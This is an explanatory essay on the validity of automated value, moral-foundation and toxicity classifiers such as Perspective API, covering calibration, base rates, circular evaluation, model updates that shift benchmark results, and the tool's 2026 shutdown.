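*d* = (2/19) × min(|*i* − *j*|, 19 − |*i* − *j*|)

Stimulation is third in the circle and tradition is eleventh, so they are eight steps apart and their distance *d* is 16/19, or 0.84. Yeste and Rosso treat any pair with a distance above 0.75 as opposites.

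A sentence can still express two opposite values, but their program requires stronger evidence to report both. Each value has a margin, which is how far the classifier's evidence exceeds the usual threshold. The program sums the margins of a set of values, adds as much as 0.1 for a pair of neighbours, and subtracts 0.2 for a pair of opposites and 0.02 for each value after the first. It then chooses the set with the highest total. Suppose tradition has a margin of 1 and stimulation, an opposite value, has a margin of 0.15. An ordinary classifier would report both, but this program reports only tradition because including stimulation would change the total by 0.15 − 0.2 − 0.02, or −0.07.

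This made the labels fit Schwartz's circle better, but arranging the values in a random order did not. F1 stayed about the same because the researchers considered only settings that preserved it.

The result is weak evidence that the theory made the detector more valid. Yeste and Rosso judged the fit by the same circle the program followed, so an improvement is unsurprising. If the circle had supplied something the classifier lacked, agreement with the annotators might also have risen. But agreement had little room to rise this way, because only 6% of the sentences expressed more than one value.

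### Do the theories hold across cultures?

Yeste and Rosso report broad support for Schwartz's circle in surveys across cultures, which is better evidence than anyone has for ARTstract's definition of freedom. But the surveys concern the values people hold, while the detector labels sentences. A politician who cares most about security may talk constantly about freedom because voters like the word. A researcher who inferred the politician's priorities from the labels would then be wrong, even if the theory was right about the politician and the detector labeled every sentence correctly.

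Moral Foundations Theory, the other common basis for these detectors, originally had five pairs of categories: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. In 2023, after studying how moral concerns vary across cultures, Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality. D3CODE used the revised list to compare annotators' moral values.

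A detector based on the original list can't make this distinction. It would probably put "Bankers shouldn't earn fifty times as much as nurses" and "Lazy people shouldn't earn as much as hard workers" in the same category. A researcher might then conclude that two countries care equally about fairness, even though people in one want more equal pay and those in the other want pay to depend on effort. Better annotators wouldn't solve the problem, because they would only apply the same category more consistently.

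### Moral foundations and hate speech in four languages

*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) combined the original moral foundations with hate speech detection. Annotators labelled 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese as hateful or not. They chose up to three moral categories for each tweet and highlighted the words that supported their choice. The researchers then asked two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, to do the same.

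The models' F1 scores for hate speech were between 0.61 and 0.84. For the moral categories, they were at most 0.44 in Italian and below 0.35 in every other test, even though a prediction counted as correct if it matched any one of a tweet's moral labels. On earlier English-language datasets, models trained on moral labels had F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.82. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the categories and scoring methods differed and the language models saw at most four examples. Newer models might also do better.

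Trager and colleagues conclude that language models have a limited capacity to reflect human moral reasoning. For three of the languages, however, the human labels came from one annotator, so a mismatch might show only that another reasonable person would have chosen a different category. The Portuguese results are more informative because two people labelled every tweet. Their kappa was above 0.6 for all the categories, although this was after they had discussed their disagreements. The models still scored only 0.23 to 0.32 in Portuguese, which suggests that they were poor at applying these categories.

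The labels are sometimes hard to interpret. "No one should suffer just because they're different" is labeled "harm", and so is a tweet telling supporters of gun control to hurt themselves. A count of "harm" labels therefore combines cruelty with objections to cruelty, much as the merged Schwartz labels combine support for a value with threats to it.

Comparisons between the four languages are also risky, because differences could reflect culture, the subjects of the tweets or the habits of a single annotator. Hateful tweets in Portuguese and Persian more often concerned violations of fairness, while those in English and Italian more often concerned degradation. Trager and colleagues attribute such differences to culture. But nearly all the Portuguese tweets came from the period when Brazil's justice minister resigned from Jair Bolsonaro's government, and his resignation would naturally prompt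 complaints about cheating and betrayal. The Italian tweets were about politics and immigration.

### Scoring good conversation

Some tools look for qualities that site operators want to encourage. Jigsaw added experimental scores to Perspective for compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities. People call these "bridging" scores because site operators can use them to promote comments that may help opponents understand one another.

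These scores also depend on a particular idea of good manners. Jigsaw's definition of reasoning requires a comment to make its points without disrespect or provocation. Under that definition, a furious comment with a sound argument about a hospital closure would score lower on reasoning than a polite comment with the same argument, and the patients' families are more likely to write the furious one. Curiosity involves asking questions to understand other people, but a gay user who has answered the same question about his private life twenty times may not welcome it from another stranger.

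Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested the effect of ordering a feed by scores of this general kind. They studied 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then showed people either more or fewer of them. People felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more. The change was more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between the parties.

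The experiment links the scores to a measured effect on readers, which most toxicity scores lack. The effect was small, though it came from only ten days of exposure. But the result can't show that warmer feelings are always better. Someone whose family the other party wants to deport may think hostility is reasonable and that a calmer feed mainly helps people with less to lose. Even a site that was open about promoting warmth between parties would still have to justify that choice to them.

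### Toxic memes

Memes combine most of these difficulties because their meaning often depends on an image, a caption and knowledge of the people or events they refer to. A photograph and a caption that are each harmless alone can be insulting together.

In *M-QUEST*, De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski (2026) built a test from 1,000 memes in an existing collection of hateful and harmless examples. They divided a meme's meaning into ten dimensions, including its text, scene, background knowledge, emotion, target community and toxicity. A language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, described each meme along these dimensions and wrote multiple-choice questions about it. People accepted both the toxicity question and its proposed answer for only 307 of the memes. In a sample of questions about the other dimensions, they accepted about three-quarters of those on text, objects and scenes but only 40% of those on the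 target community.

The finished test has 609 questions about the 307 memes. Eight fairly small open models answered between 13% and 86% correctly, and the worst two scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The three Qwen models scored 84% to 86%, well ahead of the next best at 70%. They may have had an advantage because a Qwen model wrote the questions, but that advantage can't have been decisive by itself, since an older Qwen model scored slightly higher than the one that wrote them.

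The Qwen models correctly answered about 95% of the questions on other dimensions, but only 80% to 87% of those on toxicity. One meme joked about special camp facilities "just for them". Two of the models interpreted this as welcoming and missed the implication that the campers were being kept apart. In another case, models identified the caption's references to role-playing involving a minor and a sexual act involving the speaker's girlfriend, but then linked them to the friendly look of the unrelated small marsupial in the picture.

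The scores probably overstate how well these models would handle memes in general, because the test excludes every meme whose toxicity question or answer the human judges rejected. Many of the rejected questions may have been bad, but some of the excluded memes may have been the hardest to interpret.

De Giorgis and colleagues also include propaganda as a type of toxicity. They define it as memes designed to influence opinions or actions towards a specific goal, which would include a meme encouraging people to vote. They deliberately left culture, morality and law out of their ten dimensions, although people often need to consider at least culture and morality to decide whether a joke is an attack.

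### Does an explicit theory make a detector more valid?

A theory helps a critic work out why a label is wrong. If a detector labels a complaint about nurses' pay as "cheating", the critic can ask whether the model misapplied the category or the category is too broad. This is much harder with ARTstract, where a picture may have the label "freedom" because it evokes freedom or because somebody once tagged it "America", and the critic can't tell which from the label alone.

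Psychologists can also test a theory and revise it, as Atari and colleagues did with fairness. Cronbach and Meehl wanted validity to rest on a network of predictions like those in Schwartz's circle. The circle predicts, for example, that people who value tradition highly will tend to value stimulation less. If researchers kept finding the opposite in surveys in some country, developers would have a reason not to use the detector there. Researchers couldn't use a survey in the same way to show that "America" doesn't belong in the definition of freedom.

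Annotators trained in Moral Foundations Theory also learn any mistakes in its categories. People who think the categories reflect American concerns therefore have to take up that part of the dispute with psychologists instead of annotators. This seems an improvement, because psychologists publish their evidence and other people can show when they are wrong. But a developer can easily rely on the theory's reputation without checking that it still applies to tweets.

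A theory of values is also less useful when the score is used to judge what is good. Schwartz's theory can help identify a post as being about tradition, a label that both supporters and opponents of tradition can accept. They may still disagree about whether the post is compassionate, toxic or worth promoting, and the theory gives a site no basis for choosing between their views.

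## How scores are used and what that does to validity

Before anyone can act on a toxicity score, someone has to decide what it means and what threshold to use. The people who decide usually did not build the classifier, and some want to measure something other than toxicity.

### Why 0.7 does not mean 70% toxic

Jigsaw encouraged people to read Perspective's scores as percentages. Perspective API's archived web page *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes the score as the percentage likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. According to documentation quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, gave its default threshold as "0.8 or 80%".

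This reading had some basis. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a page of notes copied from Perspective's documentation, a comment that 6 of 10 raters called toxic was labelled 0.6 in the training data. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw then normalised the model's scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a higher share than in most real forums.

Suppose the adjusted scores are exactly right for the balanced dataset, so that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in it are toxic. The odds are then 0.7 to 0.3. In a forum where a share *p* of comments are toxic, but which otherwise resembles the dataset, the odds for a comment with the same score are:

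odds = (0.7 / 0.3) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If 10% of the forum's comments are toxic, the odds are 0.26, or a probability of 21%. If 1% are toxic, the probability is about 2%.

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human labels. They sampled 1,000 tweets, spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores, from 8.93 million sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 election. Five trained annotators labelled them using Perspective's definition of toxicity. A tweet that scored about 0.7 had only about a 20% probability of being toxic by majority vote. The annotators differed in strictness, but the probabilities based on each one's labels were all well below Perspective's scores.

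The researchers then fitted a curve that converts each score into the probability implied by the annotators' labels. They tested it on held-out tweets using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. It is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for someone who gives every tweet a 50% chance. Perspective's raw scores had a Brier score of 0.25, and the converted scores had one of 0.06. Perspective already ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899. The curve applies to tweets sent to British candidates in 2017, so a researcher with different texts would have to label a new sample.

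Without such a curve, people have to pick a threshold. ModsysML's notes suggest 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for developers who filter training data, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias. The choice can change a study's findings. One candidate in the British data, Ivan Lewis, received ten tweets that scored above 0.7 but only two above 0.8, and the apparent timing of the abuse also changed with the threshold.

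### Rare comments and false alarms

A flagged comment is less likely to be toxic when toxic comments are rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. The table shows this effect in a forum with 10,000 comments, for a classifier that catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| Toxic comments | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
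| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 |

A developer who tests the classifier on a balanced benchmark gets the results in the first row, while a site with mostly civil users gets those in the last. A moderator who reviews 585 flagged comments to find 90 toxic ones may still benefit from the classifier, because the alternative is to read all 10,000. But if the site deletes flagged comments automatically, it removes more than five harmless comments for every toxic one. Perspective's documentation advised against fully automated moderation.

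Research on how common toxicity is has a related problem. In the last row, the classifier flags 5.85% of comments, although only 1% are toxic. In a second forum where 2% are toxic, it would flag 6.7%. The second forum has twice as much toxicity, but a researcher who counted flags would report only 15% more. If the two error rates are known, the researcher can recover the true share:

true share = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

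This gives 1% and 2% again. The correction fails if the classifier makes more false alarms in one forum than in the other, for example because one has more speakers of African American English.

*Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) shows how small the error rate sometimes has to be for most of a tool's flags to be correct. It used Detoxify with a threshold of 0.82 to find uncivil tweets by American legislators, and flagged 24,242, or 0.8% of the total. If the tool wrongly flagged just 0.4% of civil tweets, about half of those flags would be mistakes. The researchers sensibly chose the threshold after labelling some posts by hand.

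### Borrowing the score to measure something else

Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' review, 140 used Perspective as a measuring instrument. Another 18 critiqued it, and most of the rest compared it with other detectors. One researcher sorted the papers by hand, and a language model given the same extracts assigned the same type of use to 80% of the papers, so the boundaries between these categories are somewhat unclear.

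Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers used the scores in three ways. Some used the toxicity score to study toxicity. Others used a narrower score, such as the one for attacks on identity, as a stand-in for hate speech, and usually admitted that the two differ. A third group used the toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, without discussing how these differ from toxicity.

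Gervais and colleagues' test on congressional tweets, in which Perspective's best F1 for political incivility was 0.33, suggests how much this can matter. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flags that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of uncivil tweets that the tool finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a tool with an F1 of 0.33 found 80% of the uncivil tweets, only about 21% of the tweets it flagged would be uncivil. As the table shows, F1 also falls when the target category is rare, so some of the poor result may come from the scarcity of uncivil tweets rather than the difference between incivility and toxicity.

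*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared average levels of incivility in three American news programmes. People perceived significant differences between the programmes, but Perspective's scores did not reliably distinguish them. One common error was to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of incivility. This is a serious flaw in a tool for studying American politics, where speakers constantly refer to groups.

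Some researchers borrow toxicity scores carefully. *Distorting Prism of Social Media* (2021), which Hartmann and colleagues criticise for using toxicity scores to study incivility, defines incivility as disrespect shown through insults, profanity, name-calling, personal attacks and bigoted terms. This is much closer to what Perspective detects than a definition that includes, say, lying about an opponent. The paper's results may still be wrong about incivility in the broader sense. Motte, who studied tweets by members of Congress, used Perspective alongside a language model with a custom definition that excluded respectful criticism. If two such different instruments give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the quirks of either.

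### When the model changes without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and said it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) examines how these updates affected published results.

Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, which had used Perspective to choose 100,000 sentences, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and split each into an opening and a continuation. Developers give the openings to a language model to continue, then score what it writes. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the collection in February 2023, only about 5,200 full sentences were left in the top quarter. They report a 49% fall in toxic openings, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%.

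The new scores also made language models look less toxic. One common test has a model continue each opening 25 times and takes the highest toxicity score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, the average of these highest scores fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A developer who compared a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published ones could have reported an improvement that came entirely from the change in Perspective.

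Something similar had happened in HELM, a benchmark that Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) created in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* to compare models under standard conditions. They acknowledged that some of its measures concern contested constructs, which people can operationalise in many ways. HELM kept the toxicity scores from when each model joined, so models that joined at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring changed the share of toxic output for 13 of the 37 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place as its share of toxic output fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%.

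The ranking was fragile even before the update. After rescoring, only 1.8 percentage points separated the models in 17th and 34th place, so a small change in score could move a model many places. The least toxic models, many of them from Cohere, where several of the researchers worked, hardly changed rank. So HELM could still separate the best models from the rest, but the order in the middle meant little.

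Retraining can also distort studies of change over time if researchers score different years with different versions of a model. *Elite Political Discourse has Become More Toxic in Western Countries* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) originally used Perspective to score nearly 18 million tweets by members of parliament in 17 countries, and found that toxicity had nearly doubled over five years. A 2026 revision covers 26 democracies and uses GPT-4.1 to rate each tweet's incivility from 0 to 3 under a written rubric. The revision doesn't use Perspective because its undisclosed retraining could distort trends, and because it didn't support all the languages needed to compare the countries.

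The main finding held, since severe incivility also nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022. Both versions also linked incivility to populist parties and opposition parties. The first version found less toxicity during election campaigns, but the revision found no credible effect. The change of instrument may explain this difference, but so may the different countries and the narrower concept.

### Filtering, labelling and grading with one tool

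AI developers used Perspective at several stages of building a language model. Some removed high-scoring text from the training data. Others used the scores as labels. For example, tomekkorbak, a user of the AI platform Hugging Face, scored 7 million documents and published the 100,000 highest-scoring and the 100,000 lowest-scoring as a dataset. Developers also used Perspective to grade the finished models' output.

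Suppose a developer filters training data with a tool that wrongly flags 20% of harmless documents in African American English and 5% of those in white-aligned English. If the data has 1,000 harmless documents in each, filtering leaves 800 in African American English and 950 in white-aligned English. A model trained on what remains gets less African American English and probably writes less of it. When the same tool grades the model's output, it flags fewer passages as toxic, partly because the model writes fewer of the harmless sentences that the tool wrongly flags. The developer sees this as an improvement. Contempt in polite language passes the filter, and the tool also scores it well when the model imitates it.

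Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation, and two studies from 2021 show that the harm occurs in practice. Xu and colleagues found that detoxification made language models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities. Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, found that simple methods, including filtering the training data, greatly improved the automatic scores but reduced models' coverage of text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

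Welbl and colleagues also found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. This may be because a growing share of flags are mistakes as a model produces toxic text less often (see the table of false alarms). A developer who keeps trying to lower the score will therefore increasingly remove harmless text.

Both studies tested models much smaller and cruder than today's, so they can't show how large the loss would be now. But the circularity doesn't depend on model size. A developer can break it by having people, or a classifier trained on different data, grade a sample of the output.

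### What a shared tool was good for

Perspective was free, fast and available in 18 languages. According to Jigsaw (2021), it was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. Researchers who could never have paid annotators to read millions of tweets could score them all, and because so many used the same tool, they could compare their results. If each team had built its own classifier, nobody could have told whether a difference between two studies came from the platforms or the classifiers. Jigsaw's changes to the model reduced this benefit, but even a crude measure is useful for comparisons if it stays the same and errs equally for everyone.

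The alternatives to Perspective were often worse. In a 2025 study by Tonneau and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective was very poor at detecting hate speech in tweets representative of a day on Twitter, but still better than the academic models. In Vidgen and colleagues' test, an academic hate speech classifier had an AUC of 0.745 on its own sample of tweets, well below Perspective's 0.899. There is also some evidence that Perspective's scores reflect how people behave. *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility* (Hopp, Vargo and colleagues, 2020) found that people who admitted to being uncivil online also tended to write posts that Perspective scored as uncivil. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on Jigsaw's research into bias, but people's admissions are at least evidence from outside the annotation scheme.

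Human moderators are inconsistent too. The five annotators who labelled the British tweets had at least six weeks' experience of similar work and two more weeks of training. The most lenient called 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, and the strictest called 103. If a site divided its comments among these five people, whether a comment stayed up would depend heavily on who read it. A fixed version of a classifier would at least treat identical comments the same way.

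Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than commercial tools nobody can inspect.

### The closure and the archive

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for this kind of standalone tool. Jigsaw is not helping users migrate. Discourse's *Google Perspective API*, a page about the forum software's Perspective plugin, now points users to an alternative it describes as cheaper and more flexible.

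A site can replace Perspective with another moderation tool, but researchers will no longer be able to repeat earlier measurements. To limit this loss, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive contains six scores for each text. It also records the time of each request, because Perspective doesn't report which version of the model produced a score. It doesn't include the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets.

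The archive gives researchers a fixed baseline for future tools. If a new classifier's scores differ from Perspective's on a dataset, researchers can read the disputed texts and judge which scores are right. But the archive records only how Perspective scored texts in the summer of 2026. Researchers can't use it to recover the scores behind a 2019 study or to score next year's tweets. They could continue an old series of measurements by training a model on the archived scores to imitate Perspective, but the model would reproduce Perspective's errors and add some of its own.

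### What a successor would need

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would own. The first five are technical, and the other five concern who runs it.

| Requirement | What the successor's makers would do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each version a label that researchers can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
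| Contextuality | Let users supply the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Make scores reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open source, outside any company's control and separate from what it grades |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and annotation guidelines to outside audit |
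| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected, and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Publish regular independent audits and the changes that follow |
| Sustainability | Get funding from several institutions |

Some of these would have prevented particular failures. With version labels, for example, HELM's staff would have known when to rescore the older models. Others leave familiar questions open, such as whose agreement a score should reflect and how to protect personal data about speakers and targets. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate the cost, and they admit there is no lasting source of funding.

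They judge that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity because its makers trained it on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has thirteen fixed categories, but users request the "latest" model and OpenAI can change which model that is, which would repeat the problem with Perspective. A downloadable language model with a published policy seems closer to what they want, if researchers also publish the exact model version, prompt and settings. Törnberg and Chueri went some way towards this by sharing their rubric and human-coded tweets and training an open classifier that reproduced their main results.

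One precedent for governance is Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that began at Meta and moved in 2022 to MLCommons, a non-profit organisation. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and annotation guidelines so that researchers can at least examine the tool after it closes.

### One general tool or several narrow ones

Hartmann and colleagues want to replace Perspective with several instruments under shared management, each for a specific construct, rather than with another general toxicity score. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* gives a different reason to doubt a universal tool. In its survey of 17,280 people, LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A separate detector for insults wouldn't remove that disagreement, because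 people can also disagree about what is insulting. A tool that adapts to each user might, but researchers with differently adapted tools could no longer compare their results.

The case for a general tool is mostly practical. A volunteer who runs a small forum may not have time to choose among eight detectors or write a policy, and a rough score that brings the worst comments to the top of a queue would help. The volunteer reads the comments before acting, so a mistaken score wastes a few seconds. Researchers have less excuse for using a general score, since they publish claims about a particular construct and can usually label a few hundred texts to check whether the tool measures it.
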